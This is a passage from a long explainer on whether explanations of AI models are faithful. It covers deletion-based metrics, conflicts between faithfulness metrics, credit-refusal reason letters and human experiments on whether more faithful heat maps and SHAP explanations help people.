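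ROAD, a later version of the test, addresses a different leak. If an explanation marks a bird precisely, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD replaces retraining with *imputation*, which fills the gap with estimated values. The paper's own method regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the result with random deletions of the same size. ROAD did not remove the advantage of blurring, which improved results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

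*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that tests should use altered inputs that resemble the training data. It builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation must work the way its readers assume.

Developers can achieve this by changing the training instead of the test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a short extra round of training on many texts with hidden words, so that deleting a word produces the kind of input the model was trained on. The extra training did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, the interpretable language model described earlier, this way from the start. Their definition of faithfulness requires that the explanation predict the effect of a change to within a stated error, and that the model's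 training covered changes of that kind.

This seems the most convincing remedy, because it tests the model that people will use. But it needs the developer's cooperation, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a finished model. It also doesn't remove the conflict over "decent, not boring", which would arise even if the model had seen thousands of incomplete reviews.

### LIME and KernelSHAP in 2026

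*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows such conflicts in practice. It tests explanations of Tev1-0.8B, a small language model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table includes *leave-one-out*, which scores each word by the effect of deleting only that word.

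| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

LIME scores best on comprehensiveness, KernelSHAP on sufficiency and deletion, and leave-one-out on insertion. All three score far better than a random order on every metric, so the metrics can at least distinguish these methods from chance.

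The gap between LIME and KernelSHAP on comprehensiveness is tiny, and Delaunay explained only 100 inputs. However, LIME was ahead on comprehensiveness and KernelSHAP on sufficiency for both sets of texts Delaunay used and both types of question asked about each. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, KernelSHAP scored higher than LIME on comprehensiveness in the task above, by 0.584 to 0.577.

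On notes about emergency patients, sufficiency was often negative, meaning the model gave a higher probability when it saw only the top words than when it saw the whole note. Delaunay attributes this to irrelevant sentences that made the model less certain. Lower sufficiency is treated as better, so a negative result counts as better than zero. But an explanation that omits the words that lowered the probability arguably leaves out part of what the model did.

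Scores also depend on the model and the cut-off, which is the number of features removed. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME by removing the features each ranked highest from tabular data. For a neural network, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 when three features were removed, but the two were level when 82 were removed. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, both methods scored about 0.62 at every cut-off.

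Developers can optimise explanations directly for a good score on one of these metrics. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this with a single score, the difference between the insertion and deletion areas. Its results show how well a method can order features by that score, but they can't show that the score is the right standard for faithfulness. The paper also notes that such scores are sensitive to settings such as what replaces a deleted pixel.

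### A proof that metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, the metrics rank two explanations in opposite orders. Using a single small model, they prove that this holds for every pair of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The model has four features that are each on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The scores for the pairs that matter are:

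| Features left on | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Three explanations each give the four features a number. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, only the two features with the highest numbers count.

| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
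| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The one in the top row has zero infidelity because its numbers exactly match the effects of switching off one feature at a time, and the average here includes only those changes. It scores worst on the other two metrics because features 1 and 2 have very little effect without the others.

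Switching a feature on never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on that kind of strange behaviour. The proof shows only that such conflicts can occur, but Delaunay's results suggest that they also occur in real models.

### The three parts of a metric

To show where these conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues split a metric into three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs. The *assessment* says what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. In symbols,

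faithfulness = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

where ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses the model's scores s for each one, and 𝒜 aggregates the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of the eight are:

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | The score falls | One comparison |
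| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Restore the top features step by step | The score is high | Average |
| Infidelity | Apply a chosen set of changes | The score changes as predicted | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Larger falls go with larger totals of the features' scores | Correlation |
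| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturb everything except the top features | The score barely moves | Average |

The metrics in the table test different properties of an explanation. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the named features, sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce the output, and infidelity tests whether the explanation predicts the size of each change in the output. ROAR does not fit this pattern because it changes the model as well as the input.

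### The reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the letters discussed earlier, in which American lenders give their principal reasons for refusing credit. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how the duty to give accurate reasons applies to complex algorithms, but the statute and official commentary behind the duty remain in force.

Their example is a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for writing these letters. The procedure groups related features into factors such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and that of an approved reference applicant. The letter lists the factors with the largest shares.

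Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure implicitly uses a metric, because choosing the largest shares is the same as choosing the letter with the highest correlation between two quantities. The first is how far the predicted risk falls when some of the applicant's factors take the reference values. The second is the fraction of the letter's reasons that are among those factors. Anyone who defends the letters as faithful must therefore defend both the reference applicant and the way the metric treats factors that interact.

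The purposes of the letters help to settle the choice of reference. A letter explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is meant to teach the applicant where she fell short. Both purposes favour comparing her with someone who only just qualified, which is one of the two example methods in the official commentary. The bank's researchers allow this comparison, but illustrate their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile for every feature. With that reference, the letter could list income as a reason for refusal even when the applicant's income was high enough for approval.

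The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving the short history and the heavy credit use 2 each, so a letter that gives the two largest factors as reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

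But correcting either part of the combination would remove the full 4. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit for approval, fixing her credit use would get her the loan, but fixing only one of the reasons named in the letter would not. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would not know from the letter that she should check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone fails if the penalty of 4 applies when either factor is bad. When both are bad, changing just one has no effect, so the letter would omit the largest penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the letters counts against the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they do not supply a rule to replace it.

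A lender could report the two factors as one, since the procedure already groups features. The combined factor would have a share of 4 and rank first, but the result would then depend on who defines the groups.

### An ill-defined idea or an incomplete one

Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the goal itself is flawed. Shanklin and colleagues cite one paper in which researchers judge some of these metrics too unreliable for real use. In another paper, researchers doubt that faithfulness is a sensible aim for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items.

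They think this goes too far, and distinguish three sources of disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. They may share an idea but fill in its details differently for different uses. Or they may try to measure the same thing and make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement among the metrics they studied is mostly of the second kind. When an explanation highlights some words, it is unclear whether this means that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and nobody can judge the explanation's accuracy until that is settled.

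Two tests of faithfulness can disagree about which word matters more to a model. For the review "decent, not boring", keeping only "decent" preserves more of the model's score than keeping only "not", but removing "not" lowers the score more than removing "decent". Both results are true of the same model, and they don't conflict if we specify whether each explanation is meant to identify the word that best preserves the score on its own or the word whose removal lowers it most.

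The argument is weaker for faithfulness in general. Shanklin and colleagues include only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so these metrics unsurprisingly share a standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal steps would reject that standard, because all eight metrics give the same result for a model that computes (x + y)(x − y) and one that computes x² − y², even though the steps differ. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this view and limit their conclusion to the types of explanation and metric they examined.

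Some of the disagreement is also measurement error. A random rectangle should not score better than random pixels for any intended use, since neither contains information about the model. Better tests can reduce such errors, but they can't be used to determine what a lender should claim in a letter.

The two readings lead to different advice. Sarpong and Commey note that a method ranked highest by one metric often comes last on another, and recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This suits researchers who are developing a general method and don't know who will use it. A lender knows what its letters are for, so it should use the metric that fits that purpose and explain why. A good score would still not prove that the letters help applicants. The lender should choose the metric before seeing the results, because otherwise it could complete the definition with whichever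 metric makes its letters look most faithful.

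## Whether more faithful explanations help people more

A lender whose explanation method has a high faithfulness score still doesn't know whether applicants do any better with its letters. To find out, researchers would have to vary an explanation's faithfulness, keep everything else about it the same, and measure people's performance separately. The separate measurement is necessary because some researchers, such as Mayne and colleagues, count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model, which makes the link between faithfulness and helpfulness true by definition.

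### Heat maps with a known amount of error

In an experiment of this kind, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*) showed 200 people jagged curves and asked whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve was a random walk with a bump added at a random place, upwards for class A and downwards for class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys about as large as the bump, so people could hardly pick out the bump by eye. A heat map showed where the bump was but not which way it pointed, so people had to learn what to look for in the marked stretch.

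Baer and colleagues used a rule they wrote themselves instead of a real AI, so they knew exactly what a faithful heat map should mark. They made less faithful maps by sliding the marked region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. Each person saw maps of only one faithfulness level. People practised on 20 curves, learning the rule's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more with the heat map but no feedback. Guessing would score 50%.

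| Overlap of heat map and bump | People | Average score | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

This is good evidence that faithfulness can matter, because the groups differed only in where the maps pointed. But even fully faithful maps helped only some people. People who saw them tended to score either high or close to chance, and 23 of the 51 scored at least 80%. With 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. So the less faithful maps mainly reduced the number of people who learnt to predict the AI well.

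### A threshold or a floor

Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference. Scores fell by a statistically significant 8.1 points when overlap dropped from 85% to 70%. They did not fall significantly from 70% to 55%, and the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which would be two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

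That last result is weak evidence for a threshold. People with 70% overlap scored only 4.4 points above chance, so their scores could not have fallen another 10 points without dropping below chance. Scores had already fallen by about 7 points between 100% and 85% overlap, and by about 8 points between 85% and 70%. A steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same pattern.

The result for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This step may matter most in practice, because Baer and colleagues think existing explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much, though they add that nobody knows where those methods fall on the scale.

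The experiment can't show whether the poor heat maps were useless or worse than having no map, because everyone had one. Three earlier experiments that Baer and colleagues review suggest that explanations can do harm if they are wrong enough. In one, people identifying birds with an AI's help did worse when its explanations were deliberately misleading, especially non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, people who had worked with incorrect explanations also did worse afterwards on their own. But those experiments compared only right and wrong explanations, and they measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the AI.

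### Right predictions and wrong rules

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked people what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with fully faithful maps, 12 described the bumps, nine named the wrong pattern and two named none. Wrong answers in the experiment included the curve's overall trend and how much it varied.

Some of these people may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learnt to match shapes in the marked region with answers, without working out what the AI responded to. If so, they could predict familiar cases, like the broker who predicts a lender's refusals from tenancy, but anyone who believed that the AI used the overall trend would fail if they tried to change its answer by changing the trend.

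People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully faithful maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap 40% agreed, and with 55% overlap 37% did, although both groups had scored barely above chance. A company that surveyed its users about these maps would therefore greatly underestimate how much worse the less faithful ones were.

### Saliency maps of real networks

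Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used forward simulation with real image classifiers in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of 723, about 240 for each of three tasks. People studied 15 images in three batches, with the model's answer for each image and, in most groups, a map. After each batch, they predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. This test is harder than the one with the curves because people have to remember a general rule instead of looking at the area a map highlights.

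In one task, the network told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. In another, it distinguished leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the last, it had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the network's answers that people saw were wrong. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the network's answers after the third batch.

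| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% | 58.2% |

Over all three batches, Grad-CAM helped most with the dogs and wolves, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad helped most with the leaves. None of the six methods significantly helped with the foxes. Another group saw maps of what stands out to the eye, made without the network, and did about as well as people with no map. The gains in the first two tasks therefore came from what the maps showed rather than just from having something extra to look at.

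Colin and colleagues then measured each method's faithfulness with a deletion test. More faithful methods were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. Some of the least useful methods on the dog and leaf images had among the best deletion scores.

This is a good reason not to choose a method for its deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant. The six methods also differ in how their maps look, and for the dogs and wolves the simplest maps were the most useful. A different metric might also have given a different result, since Shanklin and colleagues found conflicts between metrics.

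Colin and colleagues suspect that the trouble with the foxes is how little a saliency map can show. A map can mark a fox's ears but can't show whether the network was responding to their length or their shape. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the regions they marked in the two classes looked alike. Even a more faithful map of the ears wouldn't show people which of these features mattered.

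### Decisions about fraud and risk

At work, people usually judge a case using the model's score as one piece of evidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight Shapley variants with different baselines on decisions of this kind. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants marked each case as a risk or not. They saw the data, the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets covered card fraud. The others covered loans, home credit, income and health in pregnancy.

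No variant reliably improved accuracy, but three raised people's confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.49 to 1.58. Multiplying the odds by 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of feeling strongly confident to 61%.

Confidence rose most with conditional sampling, which can credit features that the model never uses. But confidence rose almost as much with a variant that replaces absent features with their averages and doesn't have this fault, so unfaithfulness can't be the whole reason for the increase.

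The finding on accuracy is uncertain. For the variant with the best accuracy, the margin of error for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to about 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, they could be right anywhere from 71% to 84% of the time with them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness scores predicted how clear an explanation seemed and how confident people felt, and found no positive link. They did not report the same test for accuracy.

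Five of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Feedzai would presumably have preferred to find that explanations help, so its involvement is not an obvious reason to doubt the finding that they didn't. The researchers released the review records, so others can reanalyse those, but not the private fraud data behind them.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) showed how much such results depend on a realistic design. The nine researchers, four of whom also list Feedzai as an affiliation, repeated an earlier experiment in which explanations had seemed to make three professional fraud analysts more accurate. In the earlier experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent, every mistake counted equally, and the analysts had to approve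 or reject each order.

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same analysts but used the real fraud rate of 15% and let them pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They also counted approving a fraudulent $100 order as a loss of $300 and rejecting a genuine one as a loss of $80, so missing one fraudulent order lost almost as much as wrongly rejecting four genuine ones. The analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition.

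| Information shown | Revenue lost to mistakes | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and model's score | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same, with random features as the explanation | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant features as the explanation | 9.7% | 62 |

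The analysts were significantly slower with either TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for decision trees, or TreeInterpreter, a similar method, than with the score alone. No explanation significantly changed the revenue lost. Yet the analysts were "sure" of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

The random features are the most relevant comparison here, because they are as unfaithful as an explanation can be. With them, the analysts rated the information as much poorer and felt less confident than with real explanations, but their decisions were about as good.

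With only three analysts and about 75 frauds among the 500 orders, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP first and the random and irrelevant features last, by which time they may have learnt to ignore explanations.

### Defects that people can see

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* that heat maps clearly helped the experts they tested. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for faults. In the United States, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the first measure in the table, is the average of the accuracy on good boards and the accuracy on faulty boards, or of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions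 and the accuracy on those without.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct AI answers they followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI answers they overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists' balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI answers they followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers they overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

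The workers improved by following the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The radiologists with heat maps also followed it more when it was right, but they overruled slightly fewer of its mistakes. They still improved overall because the AI was usually right. On its own, it had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the radiologists who saw only its score.

The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so the figures for overruling it depend heavily on which five they were. One of the listed affiliations is EthonAI, a Zurich company that makes AI for factories and so has an interest in the result.

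Senoner and colleagues compared a heat map with no heat map, so they can't say whether a more faithful one would have helped more. The maps for the circuit boards marked places that differed from a faultless board. A worker who sees a missing component there has found the fault, whether or not that place determined the AI's score. A map from another network would have helped just as much if it had marked the same place.

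Faithfulness could still help with false alarms. Suppose a speck of dust makes the AI reject a good board. A faithful map marks the dust, so the worker can see that it is harmless and approve the board. If the map marked an ordinary component instead, she wouldn't know why the AI had rejected the board. But when the AI misses a fault, even a faithful map may mark nothing useful.

### Experts' trust in plausible maps

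People may fail to benefit from a faithful explanation because they judge it by its plausibility. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various models, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). For each model, they saw a faithfulness score that was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. They also saw an image with a heat map that marked either the part that mattered or an irrelevant part.

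When the maps of chest X-rays were faithful, doctors rated models 1.81 points higher if the map marked the right region than if it marked the wrong one. When the maps were unfaithful, the difference was still 1.11 points. It should have been close to zero, because a careful reader would ignore where an unfaithful map points.

The doctors relied on plausibility even when the screen showed that the heat map was unfaithful to the model. One wrote that seeing the condition in the heat map mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score. Han and colleagues conclude that people without expertise rely on faithfulness instead, but only one of the four comparisons behind that claim was statistically significant.

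The models were imaginary, and Han and colleagues drew the maps by hand. They measured trust rather than the quality of decisions. Still, the result suggests that making a map more faithful, or even reporting how faithful it is, may change little for experts who first check whether the map matches their own judgment.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can now turn a chart of SHAP scores into a plain-language paragraph. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such paragraphs on predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are only suggestive about people. Over 2,730 judgements in five experiments, the paragraphs never significantly improved accuracy on ordinary data.

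In one experiment, the readers judged how large the prediction's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time without a paragraph, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one written about a different week. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a paragraph, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, so the presence of a paragraph seems to have affected confidence more than its content did.

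In another, Lukassen and colleagues altered the past consumption data to be unusually low in cold seasons and high in warm ones, which made the predictions unreliable. Readers spotted 30% of the unreliable predictions without a paragraph and 15% with one. The paragraphs described the SHAP scores for the altered data accurately, but presented them as if the data were normal. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a model and still make its mistakes harder to notice.

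*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested similar prose with 320 people, who predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote these explanations of its own answers without SHAP scores.

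None of the styles changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues also describe XAIStories, an earlier system that turns SHAP scores into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. They also understood the model's reasoning much better, but were no more or less likely to agree with it.

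### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to conflict less when we ask what people could check and what the researchers varied.

| Study | Did faithfulness vary on its own? | Could people check the answer by looking? | Did explanations improve performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | Yes | No | More with faithful maps than with poor ones |
| Colin and colleagues | No, the methods also looked different | No | In two tasks out of three |
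| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | No, the variants differed in other ways | Rarely | Not detectably |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Only between real and random explanations | Rarely | No |
| Senoner and colleagues | No | Usually for boards, sometimes for X-rays | Yes |
| Marusich and colleagues | No | No | No |

People predicting what a model will do need to know what it responds to, and an unfaithful explanation doesn't show them. This is why sliding the heat maps off the bumps did so much damage. People judging a circuit board need to know about the board itself, so a map helps if it leads them to something they can recognise as a fault. Faithfulness matters to them mainly when the map shows that the AI has reacted to something harmless.

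A fraud analyst can rarely confirm an answer in this way. A chart may correctly show that the model gave most weight to a new delivery address, but honest customers also move house, so the analyst would have to contact the customer to find out. Without a way to check, she has only a reason that sounds sensible, which may explain why her confidence rose but her decisions did not improve.

Extra confidence can help when the AI is more accurate than the person, as it was for the radiologists. Following the AI more often then raises the person's accuracy, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. It would lower accuracy for someone who is usually better than the AI. So a study can find that explanations help without showing that they made anyone better at telling good advice from bad.

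This account fits the results, but the experiments also differed in their participants, AI systems and form of explanation, any of which could partly explain the results. There is much less direct evidence on faithfulness than the number of studies suggests. It comes mainly from artificial curves and from three fraud analysts who did about as well with random features. None of these experiments varied faithfulness for experts who could check the answer. The circuit-board experiment could be adapted to do so by giving some workers heat maps from a different but equally accurate network.

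## Proposed tests for when an unfaithful explanation is acceptable

An unfaithful explanation may be harmless to someone who only wants to predict a model's decisions in familiar cases, but it may harm someone who acts on the reason it gives. Several researchers have therefore proposed tests to distinguish helpful simplifications from misleading ones.

The earlier lending example is a hard case for these tests. The surrogate "refuse tenants" matches every decision in the lender's records, but the model reads only how long people have lived at their address. A developer who invents the two kinds of applicant missing from the records would see the difference:

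| Applicant | In the records? | Model | "Refuse tenants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant, under two years | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Owner, two years or more | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Tenant, two years or more | No | Accepts | Refuses |
| Owner, under two years | No | Refuses | Accepts |

The surrogate's output fidelity is 100% on the records, but 50% if all four kinds are equally common.

### Degrees of faithfulness

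Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers could grade a method separately for each model and task, since it may be faithful for a classifier of film reviews but not for a system that answers questions. They could also grade it by region of the input, such as a group of similar applicants, and use it only where it scores well.

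Grading the surrogate by region shows the lender where it fails. The surrogate "Refuse tenants" scores 100% for the two kinds of applicant in the records and 0% for the other two, so it becomes wrong about a tenant who buys a house and moves in.

But the surrogate can give a false reason even in a region where it scores 100%. A tenant who moved in last month and asks why the lender refused her is in such a region, and the surrogate wrongly gives her tenancy as the reason. These grades only compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's. If the developer changes only an applicant's tenancy, the model's decision never changes, so tenancy scores zero as a reason for the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact measure to later work, but they define faithfulness by how the model reached its decision, which favours the test that changes tenancy.

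*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. By that standard, comparing "refuse tenants" with the lender's records does not count as a check.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) shows how to estimate faithfulness from samples and how to calculate the number of samples needed. By a standard sample-size calculation, estimating a rate near 90% to within three percentage points takes about 385 tests. A lender that wanted this precision for each of 50 groups would need about 19,000 tests. The lender could easily run them on invented applicants, but an applicant has no way to run that many.

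### Minimum thresholds

An explanation can score high on faithfulness without being useful. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refused loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features according to SHAP, when an extra $200 of income would have got her the loan. Even if every score on the list is accurate, she probably won't learn from it that $200 would have been enough.

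Pinto and Paquette therefore require an explanation to reach a minimum level of both faithfulness and *intelligibility*, which is how well its intended user can understand it, but they don't say what those levels are. They propose measuring both with prediction tasks. They designed a questionnaire for a network that detects when students are gaming a maths tutoring program instead of learning from it. Respondents see the patterns the network has learnt and five of a student's actions. In one task they predict whether the network would flag the student. In another they choose the single change to the actions that would reverse the network's answer.

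People can predict a model's output correctly from an unfaithful explanation, although Pinto and Paquette regard this task as a very direct measure of faithfulness. In the lending example, anyone who follows the surrogate's rule, "refuse tenants", will predict every recorded decision correctly. Asking people what would reverse a decision would reveal the surrogate's error, because they would say that a refused tenant needs to own her home, and the model would still refuse her if she did. A lender that used only the easier prediction task could set a very high threshold and still approve a false reason.

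They also require *stability*, or similar explanations for similar cases. Correct explanations can fail this requirement, as in the earlier example, where a lender refused two nearly identical applicants for different reasons.

### The causal story readers infer

In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to be true to the causal story that readers take from it. People readily supply such stories, as in a 1944 experiment where participants attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. Similarly, someone who sees a translation program always make "doctor" male may decide that the program believes all doctors are men. Designers can't choose what readers will infer, so Jacovi and Goldberg want them to find out, then build a system whose behavior matches those inferences.

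A reader may take highlighted words as the summary the model based its decision on, or only as evidence for a decision it made from the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two systems that classify a mixed review of a plastic book holder as positive. One highlights passages that summarise the review, and the other highlights only the word "nice". Someone who wants to know whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision can't tell from "nice", because the unmarked words may have influenced which word the system highlighted.

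Designers would need evidence about both the readers and the system. For the system, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signals that no reader would expect. They counted punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted words of news articles and used the counts to predict one system's decisions. Their predictions were right 46.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% when they used counts from the full articles. The gap is small and, like their result for the positions of highlighted words, doesn't prove that the system used the signal.

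What readers expect an explanation to show also affects how much accuracy designers must give up. Systems that decide only from highlighted words usually made more errors than ordinary systems, about three times as many in one comparison. If readers expect the highlighted words only to be evidence for the decision, the model can use the whole text and lose no accuracy.

An applicant who reads "refuse tenants" will probably infer, wrongly, that owning a home would help, so the surrogate fails this test for her. A developer who often deals with correlated features might infer only that tenancy and refusal go together, so the lender would have to test each audience separately. The lender also couldn't assume that a warning would change what people infer. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, doctors still preferred plausible heat maps when the screen showed that the maps were unfaithful.

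### Calling surrogates summaries

Rudin proposes a much easier remedy, which is to call surrogates "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. A surrogate that wrongly gives race as the reason for a prediction of rearrest, as in the COMPAS dispute, may still accurately summarize how the predictions vary with race.

The lender could make the same change by replacing "the model refused you because you rent" with "in our records, the model refused every tenant and no owner". Whoever writes the letter can do this, and needs only the records to check that the new sentence is true.

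However, an applicant who reads that sentence in a refusal letter may conclude that she should buy a home, because she will assume the lender mentioned tenancy for a reason. Renaming the surrogate removes the false statement but may leave her just as misled. Renaming works better for researchers and journalists, who know the difference between a correlation and a cause and can investigate further.

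### Idealisations that succeed and fail

Fleisher defended LIME by comparing it to the ideal gas law. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs* ("separating idealisations from deceptive explanations"), accepts that distortions can help people understand a model, but objects that Fleisher didn't test whether particular methods succeed.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. It later dropped this simplification because the model put too much of the blame on farms. Suppose a nature reserve six kilometres from a motorway receives ten units of nitrogen from the road and ten from farms. The model would leave out the ten from the road, so farms would get all the blame. The forces that the gas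 law ignores barely affect its answer at low pressure, whereas leaving out distant road pollution strongly affected the answer to the question that mattered here, that of who was responsible.

To tell such cases apart, researchers would work through four steps:

1. **Purpose:** decide what the explanation is for and what its readers need to know about the model.
2. **Practice:** identify the kind of idealisation and justify it for that purpose.
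3. **Ideals and rules:** state the values behind the idealisation and turn them into a test.
4. **Presentation:** check that readers understand the explanation's purpose and limits.

An explanation fails if it falls short at any step or if the steps don't fit together. Sullivan tries this out with *minimalist idealisation*, which distorts only factors that make no difference to the result, and suggests three possible rules for testing it.

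| Rule | What it requires | "Refuse tenants" |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input | Passes on the records, fails for the invented applicants |
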